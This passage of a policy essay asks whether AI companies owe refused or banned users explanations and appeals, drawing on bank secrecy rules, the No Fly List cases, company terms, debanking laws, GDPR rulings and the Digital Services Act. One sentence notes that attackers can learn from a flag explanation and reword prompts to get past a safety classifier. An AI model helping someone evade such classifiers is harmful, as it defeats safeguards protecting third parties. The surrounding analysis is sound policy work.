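If the company rejects an attacker's application for a vetted tier without explanation, the attacker has to guess why. The problem could have been the passport, the age of the account, a prompt from three weeks earlier or an employer that nobody could trace. If the company gives a specific reason, the attacker can fix that fault, apply again from a new account and tell other attackers what to avoid. Even if the company gives only one reason per account, an attacker can learn many of them by applying from 50 accounts.

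Wrongly helping a user can also do much more harm than wrongly refusing one. A mistaken refusal usually means that an honest user loses some time, some work or perhaps a client. An AI company that gives the wrong person help with a pathogen or a power grid could contribute to a disaster for people who never used its product. A lender that approves the wrong person loses roughly what it lent, and bears most of the loss itself.

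Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this difference. Suppose attackers make up a share $q$ of refused users. Giving reasons lets a share $h$ of the honest users and a share $a$ of the attackers obtain access they would otherwise not have had. If a wrongful refusal costs $R$ and a wrongful approval costs $M$, explanations do more good than harm only when

$$(1-q)\,h\,R > q\,a\,M$$

Suppose 1% of refused users are attackers and one wrongful approval does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful refusals. Explanations are then worth giving only if they help honest users at more than about ten times the rate at which they help attackers. If explanations got 20% of the refused honest users approved, getting 2% of the attackers approved would cancel the benefit. How much attackers gain from explanations is an empirical question, but if a company sets $M$ high enough, even a small gain is enough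 to justify withholding them.

The weak point of the argument is its reliance on $M$, which the company chooses and nobody outside can check. A large enough value justifies any amount of secrecy. Many refusals also don't involve a large $M$. Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban. OpenAI's *Education Terms* let the company turn away a teacher if it can't verify that they work at a school. Telling these people the reason might help a few of them cheat, but it wouldn't help anyone obtain a weapon.

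A duty to explain could also make companies less willing to vet people. When it launched Trusted Access in February, OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of good-faith work, and presented vetting as a way to reduce the problem. The programme is optional, so if every rejected application brought a deadline and a possible lawsuit, OpenAI could close it to individuals and keep it for a few large organisations it already knows. Unlike a lender, which must assess applicants to stay in business, an AI company can drop a scheme for independent researchers and keep its other customers. Nobody has tested how companies would respond, but the people a new right is meant to help would be most at risk of losing access.

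### What banks may not tell their customers

In one part of American finance, the law already requires companies to withhold information from customers. A bank must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report, or SAR, about certain transactions of $5,000 or more. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the federal rule in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), requires a report even when the bank only has reason to suspect a problem. A payment can qualify if it is unusual for that customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

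The bank must not reveal the report or anything that would show it exists. If a private litigant subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) of the request. A customer can therefore be reported over one odd payment without finding out, and the rule protects the bank from liability for not telling them.

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators on September 2, gives three reasons for banning disclosure of these reports: it could alert suspects to an investigation, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file. The second reason applies fairly well to AI companies, because a reviewer who expects to defend every flag to an angry user may flag less often.

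But under the same statement, the secrecy covers only the report, not the facts behind it. A bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious transaction with the customer. It may also ask where the money came from, and say that it is restricting or closing the account because of suspected fraud. All this is lawful even if a sensible customer could infer that the bank had probably filed a report, because the regulators accept that risk so that banks can talk to customers.

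Banks often say much less. In *How Confidentiality Laws Harm Bank Customers* (Anthony, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, customers describe accounts closed without warning and staff who said they could not give a reason. Anthony blames the law, but given what the regulators say it permits, some of the silence was probably due to the banks' caution. The September statement does not require banks to say more than before.

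An AI company could make the same distinction. It could keep its detection thresholds and any police reports secret and still tell a penetration tester that its concern was a set of requests on May 3 about a particular piece of software. Anthropic reserves the right to report users to law enforcement in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and where it has done so, the reasons for SAR secrecy apply almost unchanged. But for most flagged users there is presumably no investigation to protect.

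A defender of secrecy can answer that disclosing the facts behind a flag helps people evade detection more in AI than in banking. Testing a bank's monitoring takes real money and a real account. Someone who knows which of 300 prompts triggered a classifier can reword it and try again in seconds, at almost no cost. This is a good reason to be vague about the exact wording that triggered a flag, but a weaker reason to refuse to say whether the flag came from a prompt, a document or a payment card.

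### The no-fly list

The US government's No Fly List is a harder test, because a wrongful approval could lead to the bombing of an aircraft. People on the list may not board any flight to, from or over the United States. The list is part of a larger terrorist watchlist, and the government will generally neither confirm nor deny that someone is on it. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that disclosure could reveal how the authorities identify and investigate people, who might then change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. An AI company could use the same reasoning to defend a similar policy.

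Until 2014, a traveller whom an airline turned away could complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Officials reviewed the case and replied by letter, without disclosing whether the traveller was on the No Fly List, why, or whether they could fly in future. If the traveller went to court, the government gave its evidence to the judge alone.

Thirteen US citizens, four of them military veterans, sued over the No Fly List. Ayman Latif, a former Marine, was living in Egypt with his family when an airline refused to let him board the first flight of his journey home. He lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't attend the medical evaluations in the United States. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran stuck in Colombia, spent 12 days getting home through Panama and Mexico. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the U.S. District Court for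 the District of Oregon weighed the plaintiffs' interests, the risk of error along with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. American courts use this three-part test to decide how much process the government owes someone.

The court accepted that national security weighed heavily in the government's favour. But officials could list someone on "reasonable suspicion", a low standard, and a person who doesn't know the accusation can't correct even a simple mistake. The judge cited Rahinah Ibrahim, whom an official nominated for the list by mistake in 2004. The government did not discover the error until 2013. Judicial review did little to help, because the reviewing judge saw only the evidence officials had collected, without anything the traveller might have said in reply.

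The court ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, and to give reasons full enough for them to respond. It let the government design the procedure, and suggested protecting secrets by providing an unclassified summary or by disclosing them to a lawyer with a security clearance. The government could still withhold everything if disclosure would create an undue risk, but it would have to decide this case by case, and a court could review the decision.

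Within four months the government told seven of the 13 they were not on the list. The other six received letters that identified the criterion they met and gave some of the reasons, and each had about three weeks to answer. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then reviewed the files and kept all six on the list. In *Latif v. Lynch* (2016), the same court approved most of the new procedure in principle. The government had to disclose material information a person needed to respond meaningfully, or have a witness certify why it couldn't. It didn't have to provide a live hearing, hand over the original evidence or meet a higher standard of proof.

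In April 2015 the government extended a version of this to other citizens and permanent residents. FAS's *No Fly List* describes the procedure. If an airline has refused to board someone who is still on the list after a review, that person gets a letter confirming it. They can then request a second letter, which gives the criterion and summarises the unclassified evidence as far as possible. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented the plaintiffs, objects in *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* that the process still denies people meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing. The plaintiffs lost their appeal in 2019. According to Justia's *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the court held that the criteria were clear enough as applied to the plaintiffs, even though the criteria require officials to predict crimes. The ACLU (2019) pointed out that by then the government had kept four of the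 men from flying for more than nine years, though none had ever been charged with a crime.

The results since then partly support both sides. GAO counted about 20,000 inquiries to DHS TRIP from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents between December 2021 and September 2023, of which only 289 concerned the watchlist.

| Outcome of the 289 watchlist inquiries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
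| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of it | 9 | 3% |

Four in ten of these people therefore improved their position or had their identity corrected. Some of the removals may reflect changed circumstances, such as the end of a friendship with a suspect, rather than an original mistake. Still, reviews removed almost a third of the complainants from this secret list, so reviewing it is clearly useful.

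Hardly any of the corrections can have depended on giving people reasons, though, because only nine people used the enhanced procedure to ask why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of the period, officials had moved one of them to a less restrictive list and were still considering the other eight. A supporter of company discretion can fairly conclude that a second look by someone with access to the whole file produced most of the corrections, and that an AI company could offer the same review without explaining its decisions. But we can't tell how many of the 171 unsuccessful complainants could have answered the case against them if they had known what it was.

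Neither set of rulings binds an AI company, because the constitutional duty of fair procedure applies to the government. The interests at stake are also smaller. *Latif v. Holder* discusses an earlier case, *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in which two foreign pilots lost their US licences on the basis of classified evidence. The *Jifry* court thought their interest in flying foreign aircraft abroad was slight compared with preventing terrorism, and it accepted a procedure that kept the factual basis from them. Access to a model with fewer cybersecurity restrictions looks more like a pilot's licence than the ability to go home. But even the two pilots got notice of the decision before it became final, a chance to reply in writing and a fresh review by a senior official, while OpenAI's support account offered the forum researcher no review.

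The no-fly cases weaken the claim that a dangerous subject makes any notice impossible. A company can still argue that it owes the user only confirmation that it made a decision, a general reason for it, and a review of the file by someone new.

### What users agree to

The argument from freedom of contract is simpler and doesn't depend on the threat of attackers. A shop may turn away a customer it dislikes without explaining why, as long as its reason isn't one the law forbids. An AI company sells a service on published terms, which the user accepts and which give the company the right to stop providing it. A mistaken refusal costs the company revenue and sends the customer to a competitor, so the company already has a reason to avoid mistakes. On this view, a statute would mostly add paperwork that other customers would pay for.

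The terms are broad. Anthropic may suspend or end a consumer's access "at any time without notice to you" if it believes the person has broken its terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to act if it determines that someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". Each company decides for itself whether its condition is met, and can act even if it is wrong about the user.

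These terms apply to individuals. OpenAI has separate terms for business customers and developers, and for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for ending access | Suspected breach, legal duty or, for subscribers, any other reason | Breach, legal duty or possible harm to anyone |
| Promise of warning before a suspension | None | None |
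| Refund | None after a violation; the unused part if the company ends a subscription for another reason | None unless the law requires one |
| Appeal | A form inside the banned account | Through the support team |
| Most the company will pay in damages | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees for the service or $100, whichever is greater |
| Where a claim goes | Courts in San Francisco | Individual arbitration, unless the user opts out in time; small claims courts remain open |

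Where the law allows the cap, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. A freelancer who loses a $5,000 contract because of a mistaken ban could not recover the rest. If Anthropic ends access because of a violation, it also keeps the rest of the subscription fee, and the appeal form may be the only practical way to dispute the violation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer appeals, though no credit-style statute made them do so. Bai (2023) reported in *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* that OpenAI added an appeal to its terms in November 2023. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation, and it lets members of a paused organisation request a review. Defenders of company discretion can cite these measures as evidence that firms improve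 their treatment of users when they see a reason to.

A company that offers appeals can also withdraw them. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, so it could abolish its appeals a month from now. Its terms offer an appeal to people whose accounts it has suspended or closed, which excludes failed applicants such as the forum researcher. Users who dislike these terms can leave, but the other company's are much the same. Competition has so far given people little choice about how a company may end their access, even though they can choose between models.

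### Whether a refused user can go elsewhere

The contract argument depends on refused users being able to go to another provider. For everyday work, they usually can. Several companies sell capable general models, and someone who uses one to draft letters can switch in an afternoon. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to run on their own machines, and no company can ban a person from using a copy they have already downloaded.

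Switching models gets harder the more people build on one. A firm that has connected its software to one company's API has to rewrite and retest it before moving, and its staff may be unable to work in the meantime. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, a post on a site for developers, relays a report that Belo, an Argentine startup, lost access to Claude on more than 60 accounts. Belo said the notice it received referred vaguely to a policy violation. The report is second-hand and comes from the firm's side, but it illustrates how a decision about an account can stop a whole company's work even though rival models are available the same day.

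The people most affected by trust metrics have the fewest alternative providers. A security researcher who wants a model with relaxed safeguards can't simply buy one from a rival, because the rival vets people too. Google accepts only organisations, so if OpenAI turns down an independent researcher, Anthropic is the only one of the three left. Open-weight models are also an option, but they trail the best closed ones by some months. This matters little to someone sorting through old malware, but it matters to a defender trying to find a flaw before an attacker with a newer model does.

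OpenAI predicted in February that many models capable of serious cybersecurity work, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If so, a refused researcher can use another model, but so can a refused attacker, which makes the security argument for refusing either of them, or for keeping the reasons secret, much weaker. In the inequality above, $M$ is only the extra harm an attacker can do with this model compared with the next best one. A company that argues from security therefore needs the alternatives to be poor, so it can't easily also argue that a refusal does little damage, which requires good alternatives.

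A defender can partly avoid this problem. If two companies each wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, both would refuse only one honest applicant in 400. Good vetting systems at each company would refuse nearly all attackers, so honest people could get through on a second try while most dangerous ones were still kept out. The forum researcher got through this way when Anthropic accepted them at once.

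Applying to a second company helps a wrongly refused user much less if both companies make the same mistakes. A passport that Persona can't read for OpenAI will probably fail at Anthropic too, and a one-year-old firm without public clients will have little evidence to show any company. Attackers can also try again elsewhere. If each company wrongly admits 5% of attackers and their mistakes are unrelated, an attacker who applies to both has nearly a 10% chance of being admitted by at least one. This gives the companies a good reason to share information about applicants.

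### When companies share their refusals

Banks and card companies faced the same problem and built shared lists. When a US bank closes an account for reasons such as unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, it can report this to ChexSystems, an agency that other banks consult before they open accounts. The entry can stay on file for up to five years. One bank's decision can therefore keep a customer from opening an ordinary account at many others, although each bank is free to ignore the entry.

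Mastercard's MATCH list is an equivalent for merchants. When a bank that processes card payments drops a merchant for certain reasons, such as excessive fraud or too many disputed payments, it must add the merchant to the list. Other processors check the list before taking on a new merchant. Entries last five years. A merchant that wants to be removed early generally has to persuade the bank that listed it, because Mastercard leaves the decision to that bank. An online shop that can't accept cards may have to close.

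The FCRA gives individuals the right to see and dispute their ChexSystems files, but it gives no such right to the businesses on MATCH. An AI industry list of banned penetration-testing firms would resemble MATCH.

Sharing trust scores also undermines the argument from freedom of contract. A company's freedom to choose its customers is tolerable because another company may accept the people it refuses, which is much less likely once all companies consult the same list. Someone who believes in freedom of contract can consistently oppose any duty on a company acting alone and still accept that people on a shared list should be notified and have a right to dispute their entry.

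### The debanking dispute

American conservatives who usually oppose regulating business have made a similar demand of banks. "Debanking" is a bank's sudden closure of a customer's account, and many recent complaints about it have come from conservatives, gun businesses and cryptocurrency firms. President Trump said he too lost accounts after January 6, 2021, and was given no reason.

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14331* (White House, 2025), which accuses financial institutions of restricting law-abiding people's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs or their lawful business. The order directs regulators to stop considering "reputation risk" and to have affected customers reinstated (Nelson and Moran, *Executive Order Briefing*, 2025). Regulators must also look for past and present policies that encouraged such restrictions.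 Remedies include fines and consent decrees (Texas Bankers Association, *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*). The order covers more institutions than the fair access rule from the last weeks of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold (Covington, *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues*, 2025).

Some Republican-led states have gone further and given customers a right to reasons. Under Tennessee's *HB2100*, a customer whom a bank refuses, restricts or drops can ask for a detailed explanation within 90 days, and the bank must send it within 30. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses State Requirements of Fair Access to Financial Services* (2024) reports that the law applies to insurers and to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Idaho Legislature's *Transparency in Financial Services Act* gives customers a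 similar right, and the bill text sets a deadline of 14 days. Financial Services Perspectives (2025) adds that customers in Idaho can sue. Both states make an exception for explanations that other law forbids, though Tennessee's covers only federal law. The exception protects suspicious activity reports, but after the regulators' statement of September 2026, a bank will find it harder to use it to avoid discussing the underlying facts.

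These laws resemble the rights that advocates want for refused AI users, and their supporters have little sympathy for regulation in general. They evidently concluded that a private firm's refusal can matter enough to need an explanation, even when other firms sell the same service. Stated reasons also make a ban on political refusals easier to enforce, much as they help expose discrimination in lending.

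Not everyone on the free-market side agreed. The Cato Institute praised the order for putting investigations ahead of interventions and criticised Tennessee for placing new restrictions on banks. Anthony wants Congress to lift the secrecy rules and then let banks decide what to tell people. This is the more consistent version of the case for company discretion, but it means that AI companies that choose to stay silent can't attribute their silence to the law, and customers may hold it against them.

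The comparison with banks has limits. A bank operates under a public licence, usually with government-backed deposit insurance, and an ordinary adult can hardly manage without an account. An AI company has no such licence, and most people can still manage without its most powerful model. The federal rules that followed the order in 2026 also forbid regulators to press banks to drop customers over their views or their lawful but unpopular business, but they don't cover a bank that drops customers entirely on its own judgement.

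The AI companies' terms look hardest to defend when they cover reputation. Anthropic's terms prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes could expose it to "liability, damages, or detriment of any type, including reputational harms". That wording could cover a lawful user who embarrasses the company but endangers no one. The security argument doesn't justify refusing such a user, so the company would have to defend the refusal on freedom of contract alone, against the same people who criticized banks for refusing customers over reputation.

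## The case for general rights against automated decisions, as in Europe

American law on refusals varies by industry. Lenders must give reasons to the borrowers they refuse, and a Tennessee law lets customers of large banks get them too. No such law covers AI companies, so the users they refuse get no reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead applies to a type of decision. If a company uses someone's personal data to make an important decision about them entirely by machine, that person has certain rights, whether the company sells loans, phone contracts or access to a language model. American companies that offer services to people in the EU have the same duties towards them.

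Supporters of this approach argue that a general rule on automated decisions makes a special law on trust scores unnecessary. A special law would have to define a trust score, and companies could then design their systems to fall outside the definition. It might not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google at all, since no public document shows that any of them computes a score for each user. A general rule would cover flag counts, tiers and failed identity checks, whatever they are called, and would cover new practices as soon as they began. EU legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before companies started vetting chatbot users, and a banned user in Paris can invoke it today.

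Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

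Article 15 lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in any automated decision about them that Article 22 covers. The company normally has a month to answer and usually can't charge a fee.

### When producing a score is itself the decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to share her data with her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

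In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score about someone and a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability about a person. The score itself significantly affected the applicant, OQ, because banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. If SCHUFA, the agency, had been right that only the lender made a decision, nobody could have given OQ a proper explanation. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

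The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects. SCHUFA therefore had to qualify for one of the article's three exceptions. The German court that referred the case doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

AI refusals often involve three parties too. Suppose Persona judges passports by its own criteria and OpenAI turns away nearly everyone who fails. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, Persona's result could count as the decision. If Persona only follows OpenAI's instructions, the result is OpenAI's own. A European user would have someone to ask in either case, whereas in the United States it is uncertain whether an identity check is a consumer report. The same reasoning would help someone whom a developer has blocked because OpenAI's system returned an error,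 since the developer, like OQ's bank, is acting on a judgement it can't explain.

OpenAI might reply that it knows this user only by a scrambled identifier. The Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that data stripped of names is not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot realistically identify the people concerned. The user could answer that OpenAI singles them out well enough to block them, and that the developer can tell OpenAI whose identifier it is. It is unclear which argument would win.

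The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company sends to another, but many AI refusals happen inside a single company, where an employee may look at a flag before the account is closed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023, brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that this review had been little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied the rules on automated decisions to a "fraud probability score" that Ola kept for each driver.

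Ola's score closely resembles a trust score for AI users, because a private company predicted dishonesty and used the score to manage people on its own platform. OpenAI describes human review before it cuts off an individual user of a developer's product, and a court following the Dutch approach would ask how much that reviewer could see and change. But the drivers had little trouble showing that the decisions mattered, because they depended on the apps for their income.

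### What the company has to explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The country's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency went to court, citing trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

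An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought CK needed much more: the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the process worked and of its result, but not in the form the expert had proposed. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person can't make sense of either. The company has to explain its system even if it is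 complicated, which was also the CFPB's position until it withdrew its circulars. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the outcome.

For an AI user, an explanation of that last kind might be that the account would have kept its access if OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than five requests that month. An honest penetration tester would learn far more from this than from "recent account activity", the sort of label US credit law might allow. An attacker would also learn how many flagged requests they could make without losing access. The court offered this explanation as one possibility, so a company could instead identify the requests that counted against the user without disclosing the threshold.

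Austrian law generally barred people from seeing data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

The judgment deals with trade secrets and other people's personal data, not with dangerous information. But it relies on a general limit that protects the rights and freedoms of others, and those others could reasonably include the potential victims of a cyberattack. An AI company that thought an explanation too dangerous would then have to persuade an outsider. This would answer one of the main complaints about leaving the decision to the company, which is that the company alone estimates how much harm a wrongful approval would do. It would also require data protection authorities to judge claims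 about exploit development, and few of them have the staff to do so.

The right to a copy of one's data applies more widely than the right to an explanation because it doesn't depend on how the company made its decision or how much harm the decision did. It covers data that the company generated, such as the profile that led to CK's refusal. A European user could therefore ask OpenAI for the flags on their account even after a minor restriction, subject to the same protection for other people's rights. In the US, the FCRA excludes a company's own experience with its customers, which would include most of these flags.

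Getting a flag corrected is harder than seeing it. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were the candidate's personal data, and that their accuracy depended on the purpose for which they were collected. A tester could argue that a flag meant to identify attackers is inaccurate if it marks authorised work. The company could reply that the flag is accurate because the classifier did flag the request.

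### Whether losing a model is serious enough

Article 22 applies only to decisions that have a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities assess significance by whether a decision changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long its impact lasts and whether it excludes anyone. They also treat the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect.

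That last point could help banned users considerably. A ban ends the user's contract with the company, so the user may not have to prove that the model was important to them. Someone refused a vetted tier keeps their existing contract, so they must show that the refusal affected them significantly.

| Measure | Legal effect | Similarly significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| One refused request | Unlikely | Unlikely |
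| Rerouting to a weaker model | Arguable if the user paid for the stronger one | Unlikely for one answer, more plausible if it lasts for weeks |
| Seven-day limit | Arguable, because the company suspends part of the service | Depends on the work lost |
| Rejected application for a vetted tier | Unlikely | Plausible for someone who needs it professionally |
| Ban | Probable | Plausible for someone who relies on the model for work |

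CK's case suggests that the threshold for a significant effect is fairly low, since a €10 phone contract matters much less than a mortgage. But nobody asked the Court of Justice whether the refusal had affected her significantly, and the judges assumed that it was an automated decision under Article 22. A phone is also closer to a necessity than an AI model with relaxed cybersecurity safeguards.

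A Dutch case about the social network X is more relevant. In October 2023, X made the account of Danny Mekić, a technology researcher, harder for other people to find. X's automated systems had wrongly flagged a post about a proposed EU law against child abuse material as a violation of its rules. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that this was an automated decision with a significant effect, because Mekić used the account professionally, and that X had to explain it. Mekić could still log in and post. If reduced visibility is a significant effect, losing a tool used for work for a week might be one too, although other courts are free to disagree with this ruling.

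The security researcher from OpenAI's forum, who wanted to use the model outside work and got access from Anthropic instead, would have a weaker claim than Mekić. A freelance tester with a client waiting and no other approved provider would have a much stronger claim than the researcher, even if both got the same error message.

The most damaging objection to relying on Article 22 is that a company doesn't know, when it refuses a user, whether that person's livelihood depends on the answer, and users can't be sure of their rights until a court has looked at their circumstances. A supporter can reply that companies will find it cheaper to explain all lasting restrictions than to investigate each user's finances, and that regulators could publish guidelines saying which AI refusals count. Guidelines would help, but they would start to resemble the special rules this approach was supposed to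 make unnecessary.

The GDPR also protects only individuals. An organisation that applies for Daybreak Red or Fairwind has no rights under it, though its employees may have rights over their own data.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, Article 22 would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed this change. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped the change to the article's structure in their first compromise text. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the second compromise kept the prohibition.

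The governments did want to clarify the exception for contracts. A June draft of their negotiating position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would let a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. An AI company could therefore rely on the contract exception to automate refusals even if it had enough staff to review them. Users would keep the right to human review afterwards, so the clarification mostly affects whether a person looks at the case before the user loses access.

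EU governments settled their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions could start once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. That may take a while, because members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy part, according to the campaign site behind GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The existing Article 22 applies until the negotiations end.

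Britain has replaced its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies no longer need to fit one of three narrow exceptions to make significant decisions by machine, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, listen to their side, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. For a refused AI user, this may be no worse than the EU's rule and in one respect better, since the company has a clear duty to inform them. But both rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so British users face the same uncertainty about whether their refusal counts.

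### Which parts of an AI service the Digital Services Act covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users rights that don't depend on automation or on how badly a decision hurts them. They build up with the type of service:

1. A hosting service stores information for its users. If it removes a user's content or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send a statement of reasons. The statement covers the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.
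2. An online platform also spreads users' information to the public. It must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and it can't leave them to software alone.
3. Users of an online platform can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding.

Small companies are exempt from the second and third duties.

Social networks fit these definitions easily, but a conversation with a chatbot is mostly private. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers May to December 2025, accepts that some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the act but maintains that others don't. Web search appears to be covered, since Anthropic describes how its outside search provider blocks illegal and policy-violating web addresses at its direction. Any feature that lets users publish their work publicly could plausibly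 be covered too. Anthropic also says that the EU's reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

Anthropic acts against whole accounts as well as individual pieces of content, and the boundary could produce odd results when it bans an account. A user banned for something they published through Claude.ai might be entitled to reasons, a complaint and outside review, but the same user banned for typing the same words in a private chat might be entitled to none of these. The user could argue that a saved chat history also counts as hosting, which would entitle them to at least a statement of reasons, but this is open to dispute.

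Anthropic calculates that its average monthly users in the EU are well below 45 million, the level at which the act's extra duties for very large services begin. The duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply below that level too.

The act would not help the forum researcher. It covers restrictions that a service imposes because of what a user has posted or stored, and failing an identity check is unrelated to content.

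European consumer law may fill some of the gap. In a second case that Mekić brought against X, also decided in July 2024, the Amsterdam court found that X had broken the DSA by failing to give proper reasons. The court also refused to let X rely on a contract term allowing it to limit the service more or less at will, because the term was unfair to consumers. The EU's rules on unfair terms apply to consumer contracts generally, so they could cover private chatbot conversations that the DSA does not. A term allowing a company to end someone's access at any time without notice, like the one in Anthropic's general consumer terms, could plausibly be challenged under these rules.

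### Outside review of suspended accounts

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how this right works in practice at one out-of-court body, which reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Users pay nothing to submit a dispute. The Centre asks the company for the disputed content and checks whether the company followed its own policies.

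| Dispute | Eligible cases | Decided after seeing the content | Company overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User's own content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Harmful content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The first row most resembles an AI ban and is by far the weakest. The Centre properly reviewed less than 3% of the eligible suspensions because the companies rarely sent the content behind them. Some companies said they couldn't find it, others sent the profile text instead, and some argued that suspensions for repeated violations were outside the Centre's remit. When a company sends nothing for 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default. These decisions made up 72% of the total, but the company does not have to restore the account, and the Centre says frustrated users write to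 it every week.

A review can work when the company cooperates. A Romanian user complained in March 2025 that TikTok had suspended their account for hate speech. TikTok supplied the post two months later. The Centre found that it didn't attack a protected group, and TikTok carried out the decision. On average the Centre took 65 days to decide a case.

The 35% doesn't measure how often companies suspend accounts wrongly, because it covers only people who cared enough to complain, and only the few cases where companies sent the evidence. AI companies would have more reasons than social networks to withhold evidence. Disputes with social networks mostly concern things people have posted, whereas AI companies' evidence would consist of private conversations, perhaps including working attack code. For some organisations, OpenAI has agreed not to keep those conversations at all. Users could sometimes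 supply their own prompts, but the reviewers would then need enough expertise to tell authorised security work from preparation for a break-in. The Centre applies each company's own rules, so a similar body for AI could correct a misapplied rule but not one that was too strict.

### What the AI Act adds

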